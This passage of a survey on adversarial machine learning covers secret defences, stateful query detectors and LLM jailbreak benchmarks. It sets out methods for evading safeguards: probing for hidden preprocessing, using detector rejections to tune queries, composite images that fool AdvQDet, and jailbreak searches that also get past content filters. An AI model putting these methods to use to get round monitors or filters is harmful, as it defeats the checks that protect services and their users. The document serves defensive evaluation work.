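Here A(x) is the adversarial example that the ordinary attack makes from x, h is the activity in a hidden layer, and φ̃ is the attacker's estimate of the signature. The defence works only if ordinary attacks produce activity close to the signature, so the average of that activity must be close to it too. The more reliably the defence detects ordinary attacks, the better her estimate will be. Carlini reports that the defence also fails against this attacker, though he gives no separate detection rate. He needed two and a half hours from first looking at the code to the final break.

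Resetting the trap wouldn't help for long, because the maker would have to train new weaknesses into the classifier and the attacker could estimate the new signature in the same way. Replacing a secret is useful only if the maker can do it faster than attackers can extract it. Proofpoint had a better case here because its spam rules changed constantly.

Carlini called his break partial because he tested only the basic version. Shan and colleagues, who had worked with him before publication, added several traps per label and a signature based on a random selection of neurons, which the defender can keep changing. They described their results for these measures as preliminary. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, later attacked a version with random neuron selection, giving the attacker full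 knowledge of the detector. The original evaluation had reported a 2% attack success rate. With the same perturbation budget, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time against a detector that rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, and 93% of the time against one that rejected half of them. Any protection the random selection gives therefore depends entirely on its staying secret, though the result doesn't show that an attacker could discover the selection unaided.

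Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, use a similar deception. They put an extra network in front of the model they want to protect and let attackers query the combination as often as they like, while the protected model on its own stays "completely hidden". Adversarial examples that fool the combination often fail against the protected model, or get a different wrong label from it, so the system can compare the two answers and flag a picture when they disagree. If attackers can tell when a picture is flagged, they learn something about the hidden model with every query. Bernhard and colleagues' threat model covers an attacker who prepares examples on the combination and hopes they transfer to the protected model, but not one who uses the flags to improve them.

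### Recovering a hidden resizing step

The marketplace's secret resizing method would make a naive attack much less effective. Suppose the method shrinks a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each small patch. Changes to the discarded pixels, about 95% of the total, don't affect the label. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes most of her alterations and many of her queries.

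Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured the effect on attackers who see only labels in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. HopSkipJump fooled a photograph classifier with an average alteration of 3.6 in the L2 norm without preprocessing, and 16.5 with a resizing step of this kind. Running such attacks for longer didn't close the gap; in a test with a similar attack, the alterations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries.

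An attacker who knows the resizing method can bypass it. She shrinks the photograph herself and attacks the small version, which is already the right size, so the site's resizing step leaves it unchanged. Once she has a small picture that fools the classifier, she calculates the smallest change to the original photograph that will produce that picture after resizing. This brought the average alteration back down to 3.7. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that knowing the preprocessing matters more than having a better attack algorithm.

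She can identify the resizing method by guessing and checking. First she looks for two nearly identical pictures that get different labels. Sitawarin and colleagues' search ends with a pair that differ in one pixel by one step out of 255, and it takes about 40 queries. These pictures are so close to the boundary that almost any further change will give them both the same label. Then she guesses a method, such as a particular algorithm with an output size of 224 pixels. For each picture in the pair, she submits a noticeably different one that this method would shrink to exactly the same result. If the guess is right, the labels can't change, because the classifier receives the same input. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably flip. She repeats the check with other pictures until she is confident, or moves on to the next guess.

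Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers that anyone can query through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. They could check most of their answers because the site publishes the settings. The attacker needed about 49 queries on average when she considered only common sizes and two common algorithms, and 632 when she considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. Finding how much of the picture a system crops away took 52 queries, and finding the JPEG quality setting took 70.

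The marketplace's maker chose from about a hundred plausible combinations, so a seller might expect to find the right one within a few hundred uploads. She can then use the result for all her photographs. The method can identify only preprocessing on her list of guesses, so an unusual custom design would take more work. She also has to upload many nearly identical pictures, which a monitor might notice. But testers who didn't know about the resizing step could easily mistake its effect for robustness, and a few hundred queries might remove most of that effect.

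### Secrets that leak through software

When a company installs a secret component on its customers' devices, attackers may be able to extract it instead of deducing it from the system's answers. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash, a network that gives similar pictures the same short code, to check photographs against known images of child sexual abuse. Within weeks, a developer had extracted the network from Apple's existing software and published instructions for rebuilding it, and others had made unrelated pictures with matching codes. Apple also planned a second check on its own servers, using a network it had not released, so the extraction didn't expose the whole system.

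The same problem would affect AprilPyone and Kiya's defence in a self-driving car. Every car with the same model would need the same key, and someone who took one car apart might recover the key for all of them. Rakin and colleagues propose their disguised circuits partly to prevent this kind of inspection.

Source code can leak too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The leak exposed two measures against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. One secretly added definitions of made-up tools to the model's instructions. The other replaced the model's reasoning between tool calls with a summary.

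The two measures, which are unrelated to adversarial examples, depend on secrecy to very different degrees. A competitor who knows about the made-up tools can look for traces of them in the answers she has collected and delete those answers before training. Knowing that the reasoning is a summary doesn't help her much, because she still can't recover what the summary left out. The leak therefore probably weakened the first measure much more than the second.

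## Detecting attackers by their queries, and attackers who persist

An attacker has to send many nearly identical pictures to work out a hidden resizing step, estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary. The marketplace's monitor, which stores past uploads and looks for such sequences, is a stateful detector. Such a detector is meant to catch the attacker before she finishes, but it doesn't make the classifier harder to fool, so its value depends on how many accounts she has and how long she keeps trying.

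### How a stateful detector works

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the idea with a detector that handles each query in four steps:

1. **Encode.** A neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its makers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy. Comparing pixels directly would be easier to evade, since a small shift changes most of the colour values.
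2. **Compare.** The detector measures the distance from the new list to the lists for the same user's earlier queries, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. **Respond.** If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account, either at once or after a few more queries.
4. **Clear.** The detector empties that user's store after a detection. It also discards old queries after a fixed time or when the store is full.

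If E is the encoder, τ the threshold and x₁, …, x₅₀ the user's 50 most similar earlier queries, the detector flags a new query x when

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_j)\rVert<\tau$$

A banned attacker can open another account, so Chen and colleagues counted how many detections an attack triggers before it succeeds. On CIFAR-10, an attack that follows the classifier's boundary always succeeded eventually, but it averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. That is one detection for every 51 queries, about the highest rate possible for this detector, which needs 50 stored queries for comparison. The most successful adaptive attack, which used a trained network to disguise each query, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. An attacker would therefore need roughly a hundred accounts to produce one doctored picture.

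### False alarms

A higher threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a simpler detector that flags any two queries within a distance τ of each other:

$$P(\text{detection})=P\big(\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x)\rVert\le\tau\big)$$

$$P(\text{false alarm})=P\big(\lVert E(x_1)-E(x_2)\rVert\le\tau\big)$$

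Here x and x + δ are two queries from an attack, where δ is random noise, and x₁ and x₂ are unrelated pictures from honest users. Raising τ raises both probabilities. The attacker can make detection less likely by adding more noise, but Hooda and colleagues found that this makes her gradient estimates worse. A detector can therefore slow an attack even when it misses most of the queries.

The false-alarm rate also rises as the detector stores more pictures. Suppose two unrelated pictures match one time in a million, matches are independent, and a single match is enough to flag a query. With a million stored pictures, the detector would flag 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 of honest uploads, or about 63%. Keeping pictures longer helps catch patient attackers, but it requires a very low false-match rate.

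Legitimate users often send similar images too. A seller may upload six photographs of the same chair, and a security camera sends almost the same frame all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight, a detector from 2022, on sequences of camera stills. With its default settings for ImageNet, it mistook 96 of 100 sequences for attacks. After they tuned it for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the stills, but it caught only 41 of 100 real attacks, compared with all 100 before tuning.

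Their own detector also checks whether the classifier's scores drift. Scores tend to drift during an attack because each query builds on the last, while the scores for camera stills vary without a trend. In the same test, the detector caught all 100 attacks and flagged no stills. But it is slower, taking about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet. DPAttack often needs fewer than that against an undefended classifier, so it could finish before the detector identified it.

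### What rejections tell the attacker

The 2019 detector lets each account make about 50 queries before it can flag an attack, so an attack that takes Q queries needs roughly Q/50 accounts. This was a serious obstacle when attacks took thousands of queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks, most of them newer, against the detector, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time. Square Attack needed two accounts on average. Some of the improvement on the earlier 97 accounts comes from an easier task, because Square Attack uses the model's scores and accepts any wrong label. But an attack that used only labels and aimed for a specific wrong one still needed just 21 accounts.

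Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from all users, so extra accounts give an attacker no advantage. It computes short fingerprints from parts of each picture and rejects a query that shares too many with an earlier one. Its makers reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried, but each attack ended at its first rejection. When Feng and colleagues let the SurFree attack replace a rejected query with another random one and continue, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 79%.

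Their full method, OARS, also uses the rejections. The attacker can infer from a rejection that two of her queries were too similar, and from an ordinary answer that they were different enough. By trying larger and smaller differences, she can find roughly the smallest one the detector allows, then space her later queries accordingly. Like the stage feedback from a pair of filters, the rejections let her solve one problem at a time. She doesn't need to know which detector the service uses.

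OARS raised the success rate of one gradient-estimating attack against Blacklight on ImageNet from 0% to 100%, with 10,551 queries on average. Against each of the four detectors in the study, at least one attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on every dataset tested. A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At commercial prices, the extra queries needed to evade a detector cost the attacker between about $1 and $18 per picture.

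A service could hide its rejections by returning a random label instead. Feng and colleagues point out that, under this policy, anyone who submits the same unaltered photograph twice may get a wrong label the second time.

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that handles this better. It uses a stronger encoder, trained partly on adversarial examples, and flags any query that resembles even one earlier query in the shared store. The service can then return its stored answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new about the classifier. Wang and colleagues tested the detector against seven ordinary attacks on five image sets, and against OARS versions of six of them on two sets. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries, every attack had a success rate of 0%. The detector flagged the ordinary attacks after 2.66 queries on average.

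Lee and colleagues also report a 0% success rate for OARS against their detector's similarity check, but this is much weaker evidence. They used 20 pictures from each dataset, and no successes in 20 independent tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their version of OARS also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with the same two underlying attacks. The classifiers differed, and the settings may have too, but failing to reproduce a known break makes their version a poor test of the new detector.

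### Twenty-two runs against AdvQDet

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested AdvQDet and two other detectors whose makers had claimed that OARS never succeeded against them. For AdvQDet they designed a new attack, DazzlePatch. Each query shows the central part of the target photograph inside the border of a different unrelated photograph. This makes the queries look less alike while the attack gradually alters the centre. At the end, the attacker puts the original border back. The perturbation budget applies only to this final picture, so the composites don't violate it.

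They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with up to 700 queries per run and assumed that the attacker could see scores. After each run, they retried the photographs on which the attack had failed, using new random choices, as an attacker might once the detector had cleared its store. They raised the budget when progress stalled. Their table counts restarts, so 9 restarts means 10 runs. The last column below gives the average success rate per run since the previous row, among photographs on which the attack had not yet succeeded.

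| Runs completed | Budget ε | Photographs fooled so far | Success per run on those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 42 (21%) | 21% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 69 (34.5%) | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 78 (39%) | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 108 (54%) | 4.6% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 151 (75.5%) | 10.0% |

The original claim was for a budget of 0.05, so only the first three rows bear on it. They refute it, since the attack succeeded on 21% of photographs in a single run, with no restarts. The 54% and 75.5% include successes from larger changes, up to 23 steps out of 255 instead of about 13. Both figures are cumulative. The 151 photographs in the last row include the 78 that the attack succeeded on at 0.05, so 75.5% is not the result of 22 runs at 0.09.

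Restarts can make a weak attack look strong, or a persistent attacker dangerous, depending on how one looks at it. If every run had the same chance p of fooling every photograph, and the runs were independent, the share fooled after n runs would be

$$S_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting S₂₂ to 0.755 gives p = 1 − 0.245^(1/22), or about 6%. On these assumptions, even if a detector stopped 94% of runs, an attacker who tried 22 times on each photograph would succeed on about three-quarters of them.

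The assumptions don't hold exactly. A constant 6% success rate per run would give a total of 6% after one run and 47% after ten, but the actual figures were 21% and 39%. Some photographs are much easier to attack than others, and attacks succeed on those first. At a budget of 0.05, the success rate on the remaining photographs dropped from 21% in the first run to 1.4% per run by the end, and it rose again only when the budget increased. Another ten runs at 0.05 would probably have added little.

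The runs also aren't independent. They use the same method on the same photograph and classifier, and differ only in their random choices, so if one run fails on a photograph, the next is likely to fail too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attack always succeeds on a fifth of photographs and never on the rest. Its success rate is then 20% after one run and still 20% after a hundred, whereas the formula would predict almost 100% after a hundred. An evaluator can't calculate the effect of restarts from the single-run rate alone, and therefore has to run them.

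Ali and colleagues also found that randomly cropping each picture is a partial remedy. It removes some of the misleading border, which makes the composites easier to match. Cropping reduced the success rate from 75.5% to 49% after 22 runs, and from 39% to 21.5% after ten runs at the original budget. In these tests, the attack didn't adapt to the cropping. When the attack used a smaller central patch, more averaging and 5,000 queries instead of 700, the success rate of a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

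When a user's picture matches somebody else's, AdvQDet hides the detection by returning the answer to the other picture. This can give honest users wrong answers. On a set of German traffic signs, at its own threshold for that set, AdvQDet wrongly matched 73% of "speed limit 80" signs with signs of another class, so a user who submitted one of them might get the wrong speed limit.

The other two detectors did worse. QPA, which groups similar queries into graphs, failed on 67.5% of photographs after five runs at a budget of 0.05 per colour value. GWAD, which looks at how each query differs from the last, failed on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures in a single run at the same budget. But the original claim for GWAD assumed a limit on the overall size of the change, and only 14.9% of pictures were successfully attacked within that limit. Reducing the budget to 0.01 per colour value raised this to 63.7%,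 which is the fairer figure to compare with the original claim.

### Accounts, resets and waiting

A restart helps only if the detector has deleted the queries from the previous run. No company can keep every query forever. Wang and colleagues estimate that a million users with 100 queries each would fill about 95 gigabytes, and the store would keep growing. Ali and colleagues note that Wang's paper doesn't discuss how often a company would have to clear it. QPA clears its store every 24 hours. If AdvQDet did the same, an attacker who waited for a reset after each run could finish 22 runs in about three weeks and could work on many photographs at once.

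Designers of earlier detectors expected waiting to take much longer. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attack that would otherwise be detected 97 times would take more than a year if the service kept queries for 100 hours and the attacker paused to avoid each detection. The Blacklight paper estimated about three years with daily resets. These estimates hold only for the attacks they are based on, and a more efficient attack can reduce the time from years to weeks.

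If the store instead keeps a fixed number of queries, the attacker can fill it with unrelated pictures until the old ones drop out. Chen and colleagues estimate that this costs about $1,500 per adversarial example for a store of 10,000 queries per user, compared with $20 without the defence. Flushing a large store shared by all users would cost more, though other customers' queries would also help push out the attacker's old ones.

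What the service does after a detection matters just as much. In the first run of DazzlePatch, AdvQDet flagged about 280 of 700 queries (41%). This does little to hinder an attacker if the service only returns an old answer to each flagged query. If it banned an account for every flag, she could lose hundreds of accounts in a single run. Accounts therefore still matter with a shared store, because the service can ban them or limit their queries.

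DazzlePatch also ignores the answers to flagged queries, so the attacker has to recognise those answers. This should be easy for an attacker who sees full scores, because a stored answer would exactly match an earlier one. It would be harder with only labels. Ali and colleagues suggest that a label-only version could work but leave it to future research.

None of these detectors can catch an attack that somebody prepares on a surrogate without querying the target. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with adversarial training on examples from several other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

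### When refusals cost more

Even without a stateful detector, a site that refuses fifty gun photographs from one seller may well close her account. Most studies of query attacks ignore this and count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a different measure:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{refused}}\,c_{\text{refused}}$$

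Here c₀ is the cost of any query and c_refused is the extra cost when the classifier recognises the picture as prohibited. In their tests, the classifier recognised the picture as prohibited in at least half of the queries in every existing attack. On ImageNet, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reach an alteration of 8/255, and 244 of them would have been refused. If each upload costs the seller a tenth of a cent, the 328 queries cost 33 cents. If each refusal also costs her a dollar in replacement accounts, the total is over $244.

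She can reduce the number of refusals by searching differently. Suppose she is looking for the boundary between an altered picture that the site accepts and the original, which it refuses, and the two are 1,000 steps apart. Halving the range each time takes about ten uploads, of which the site refuses about five. If she starts from the accepted end and moves one step at a time, she gets only one refusal but needs about 500 uploads on average. This is worthwhile only if one refusal is worse for her than making about 120 ordinary uploads. A compromise is to take steps of 32 until the first refusal, then return to the last accepted picture and take single steps until the second refusal, which needs at most about 63 uploads in total.

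With changes like these, Debenedetti and colleagues cut refusals for RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but increased accepted queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, the new version reached an alteration of 32/255 with a median of 79 refusals instead of 172. Some other attacks needed a much larger increase in accepted queries to reduce refusals. One version of HopSkipJump cut refusals by a factor of at most 1.8 but needed at least 350 times as many accepted queries.

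*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises this work for neglecting the cost of accepted queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred refusals. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred refusals would be enough to alert a defender. Both objections are stronger if the service also has a stateful detector. An attacker who avoids refusals by moving towards the boundary one step at a time submits a long run of nearly identical accepted images, which makes her easier for that detector to catch.

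Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and refused queries separately, so that each company can weight the two counts for its own system. For a service like the marketplace, testers would also need to count the queries the monitor flagged, because an accepted picture can still reveal that the seller is attacking the system.

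## Full knowledge or realistic access: which attacker to assume

A seller who must limit how often the classifier refuses her is a much weaker attacker than someone who has the classifier's parameters. Researchers disagree about which of the two a defence should withstand, and many defences that stop the seller do little against the stronger attacker.

### The case for realistic access

The seller has no lawful way to get the classifier's parameters. An employee could leak them to her, but an employee with that much access could probably approve the gun photograph by hand. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that this is typical, and that a company whose attackers have inside access to its model has a bigger problem than adversarial examples.

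The critique's main example is a published attack on a hospital system that looks for staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to see one particular record and opens others as cover. She can read the detection model's parameters and knows some or all of the hospital's access log. When she knew the whole log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the cover requests. When she knew only part of it, it succeeded for 70% of the target requests and 25% of the cover requests. Even partial knowledge is a generous assumption. The critique puts 30% of a week's log at 24,749 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. The 140 leaves out repeat visits to a record and anything she learns from colleagues, but 30% of the log is 177 times as many requests.

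A model is also only one part of a system. A company can limit accounts, watch for odd behaviour and call in a human. Attackers usually have to study a target before they can exploit it, often by sending a burst of strange queries that the company could notice. The standard adaptive test skips this stage because it starts with an attacker who already knows what she needs. Defences have followed the tests in focusing on the model itself. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, either filter out adversarial inputs or make the model handle them better.

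The critique also objects that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect, even against future attacks, while they let attack papers assume any level of access. A defence that only slows attackers down falls short of that standard, although the delay may give a company time to respond. For example, a white-box attacker immediately removes the effect of the marketplace's hidden resizing step, so the step doesn't improve the robustness measured in a white-box test. A seller might need a few hundred uploads to work it out, and if the site closes accounts after twenty refusals, many sellers would give up first.

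This argument is strong when every attacker has to do the work herself, but much weaker when one attacker can do it for all of them. The first seller to identify the resizing method can post it on a forum, and other sellers then don't have to work it out. A limit on uploads, by contrast, hinders each seller every time. Some ordinary attackers also know more than the argument implies, because many companies use filters that anyone can download.

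### Evidence that attacks are overstated

Researchers have often tested black-box attacks under easy conditions, against undefended models or with large perturbation budgets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 of these attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with a smaller budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest attacks that rely on a surrogate model, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model and 2.17% of the time against one with a defence from 2020.

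The attacks succeeded more often when they took account of the defence. Using an adversarially trained surrogate rather than an ordinary one raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points. An attack called BASES combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to weight them. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, though it still failed about seven times out of eight.

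So attacks on undefended models exaggerate the danger to adversarially trained ones, but that is little reason to abandon white-box tests. Djilani and colleagues found that models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better, and they suggest that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

Commercial services may be harder targets too. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) attacked cloud services directly instead of models on their own computers, and argue that common mistakes made the attacks look more efficient than they are. This would be less reassuring to a provider if the attacks did not allow for the service's preprocessing, because allowing for it made a large difference in tests by Sitawarin and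 colleagues.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Most jailbreak studies attack a model on its own, while companies usually add filters. The team ran ten attacks against seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked whether six filters would have caught the attacks. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

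A company can't choose its filter after seeing the attack, though. It has to pick one in advance or run several at once, which produces more false alarms. PromptGuard, one of the two filters that caught the most attacks, also flagged every harmless request in a separate test, so a company that ran all six filters would have refused all of those requests. The other top filter, OpenAI's o3 model, flagged 99% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones. The harmless requests were on the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

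The attacks in the main experiment also ignored the filters. In a small additional test with one model and OpenAI's moderation filter, Xin and colleagues tried an attack that took the filter into account. The attack was an automated search that rewrites a request until it succeeds. Without the filter, it succeeded 97.6% of the time. With the filter, the rate fell to 28.4% when the search ignored the filter, but only to 88.3% when the search continued until the output also passed the filter.

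### How much secrecy contributes

People who test with full knowledge don't have to deny that ignorance slows attackers down. They can ask a defence's maker to measure how much of the benefit depends on it. Let s₀ be the attack success rate without the defence, s_H the rate when the attacker doesn't know about or allow for the defence, and s_F the rate when she does. Then

$$s_0-s_H=(s_0-s_F)+(s_F-s_H)$$

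The left side is the apparent benefit of the defence. On the right, the first bracket is the part that remains when the attacker has full knowledge, and the second is the part that depends on the attacker lacking that knowledge.

The moderation filter's apparent benefit is 69.2 percentage points, of which 9.3 remain when the search allows for the filter. The split isn't exact, because that search also averaged more rounds, 3.42 instead of 2.03. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make an attack take more effort even for someone who is trying to evade them. That is true, but the extra effort here was less than a round and a half of automated searching. A stricter filter might have done better.

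Defences vary a lot in how much of their robustness depends on the attacker's ignorance. For the hidden check that Nasr and colleagues attacked, secrecy lowered the attack success rate by only 19 percentage points. If a maker reports only the success rate of uninformed attackers, customers can't tell how well the defence will work once attackers learn the secret.

### A game about hiding a defence

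Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether it helps a provider to hide even the fact that it has a defence. They tested nine transfer attacks on 92 undefended and 89 defended image classifiers. The attacker couldn't query the target, so she had to choose a surrogate in advance. The table shows the average share of pictures the target got wrong:

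| | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Undefended surrogate | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 25.3% | 20.4% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target, so an attacker wants to know which kind of target she faces. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In both, the provider chooses whether to defend its model, aiming for as few errors as possible, and the attacker chooses a surrogate, aiming for as many as possible. The attacker doesn't know the provider's choice in the first game but sees it before choosing in the second.

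Given the CIFAR-10 averages, the provider gains nothing by hiding whether its model is defended. A defended target makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the provider always defends. The attacker can work this out and use a defended surrogate.

ImageNet is slightly different because the defence reduces ordinary accuracy by more than it helps against a defended surrogate. Against that surrogate, an undefended target makes 31.3% errors and a defended one 32.3%. The provider can therefore gain by secretly leaving its model undefended about 8% of the time. The attacker then has a reason to use an undefended surrogate occasionally, although this works poorly whenever the target is defended. The error rate falls from 32.3% to 32.2%.

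Fenaux and colleagues solved a separate game for each attack instead of using the averages. Averaged over the nine attacks, knowing the provider's choice gained the attacker 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When she could also choose the best attack, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

They conclude that hiding the defence benefits the provider. The benefit in the game is tiny and depends on restrictive assumptions. The game assumes that both sides know all the success rates, that the provider cares only about errors under attack and doesn't separately count mistakes on honest users' pictures, and that the attacker can choose only one surrogate. If she could submit two pictures, she could build one on each kind of surrogate and would hardly need to know about the defence. The game doesn't cover secrecy about how a defence works, which could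 be worth much more.

The choice of surrogate matters far more to someone testing a defence. Fenaux and colleagues found that letting the attacker use defended surrogates multiplied the damage by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. A tester who used only undefended surrogates would have made the defended models look much safer than they were.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

A tester can avoid some of this argument by stating what an attacker has and measuring what she must spend. AI developers tend to describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each model with its predecessor, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a statement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. This can show that a model has improved, but not how it compares with competitors' models.

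For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against several companies' models, using ordinary paid access and judging the models' replies. They combined 67 known or adapted techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 dangerous requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

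| Model | Week tested in 2026 | Universal attacks, random set | Universal attacks, expert set | Headline cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An attacker with a customer's access and a small budget could break both Grok and Gemini, so a stronger attacker could too. These results therefore don't depend on whether we assume the attacker has full knowledge.

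The exact prices are less reliable. The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random attacks by the number of universal ones found. But an attacker needs only one, and these averages count minor variants of the same attack as separate finds. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first universal attack. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, this was $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply first and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. FAR.AI's launch statement gives $24 for the same area. The price therefore varies by a factor of about 40 depending on how it is calculated, although the ranking of the models stays the same.

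The launch statement also says the $58 attack got harmful information in every area tested, but according to the technical report, neither set of attacks included a universal one against Grok 4.5 in biology.

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations do. The figure of over $14,000 is roughly what an attacker would spend on average at that rate. A lucky attacker could spend much less, and the figure doesn't cover one who uses a method outside the 67 techniques.

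Timm and colleagues left out attacks that use a model's answers to improve the next attempt, because these cost too much to run on so many requests. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore withstood attackers who didn't adapt to them. FAR.AI fairly describes the test as a minimum standard, since passing it is only modest evidence of strong safeguards, though failing it is strong evidence of weak ones.

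The prices cover model usage but not building the attack software or replacing banned accounts, both of which would make a real attack more expensive. However, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people identified in a sample, so the true number of universal attacks may be higher.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Safeguards can also change without an announcement. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test shifted from one day to the next, probably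 because companies were adjusting the systems around the models.

Testers who can spend longer on one model have had more success. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from when GPT-5 was recent, Davies describes two years of work with most of the leading AI companies. His team found a jailbreak for every model it tested, though newer safeguards made this significantly harder.

### One attempt and millions of attempts

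Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its November 2026 results for requests about chemical and biological weapons were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks included single messages and longer conversations.

Nobody can convert these rates into FAR.AI's prices. A model might comply on 3% of attempts because a few requests easily get past its safeguards, even if it has no universal weakness. The rates also don't show how well a persistent attacker would do. Repeated attempts may keep failing on the same requests, as they did on the same photographs in the tests of AdvQDet, or the attacker may learn from her failures and improve.

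Gray Swan also runs public competitions with cash prizes, in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, a participant who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average rate per message therefore doesn't show how much participants differed. Some were evidently far more skilled or persistent than others, and a company's risk depends mostly on such people.

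### What the tester is allowed to see

The attacker's access and the tester's access are separate choices. The marketplace can assume that sellers will only upload photographs and still give its testers the classifier's parameters. The parameters help a tester make up for lack of time, since she may have two weeks while sellers have years and can share what they learn. When she finds a weakness this way, she can then check whether someone with only a seller's access could exploit it.

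Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what a tester without inside access can miss. Suppose that, through some accident of training, the marketplace's classifier approves any gun photographed on tartan cloth. Tartan appears in a fraction ε of the test photographs, and the classifier is otherwise perfect. The chance that m random test photographs include no tartan is

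$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

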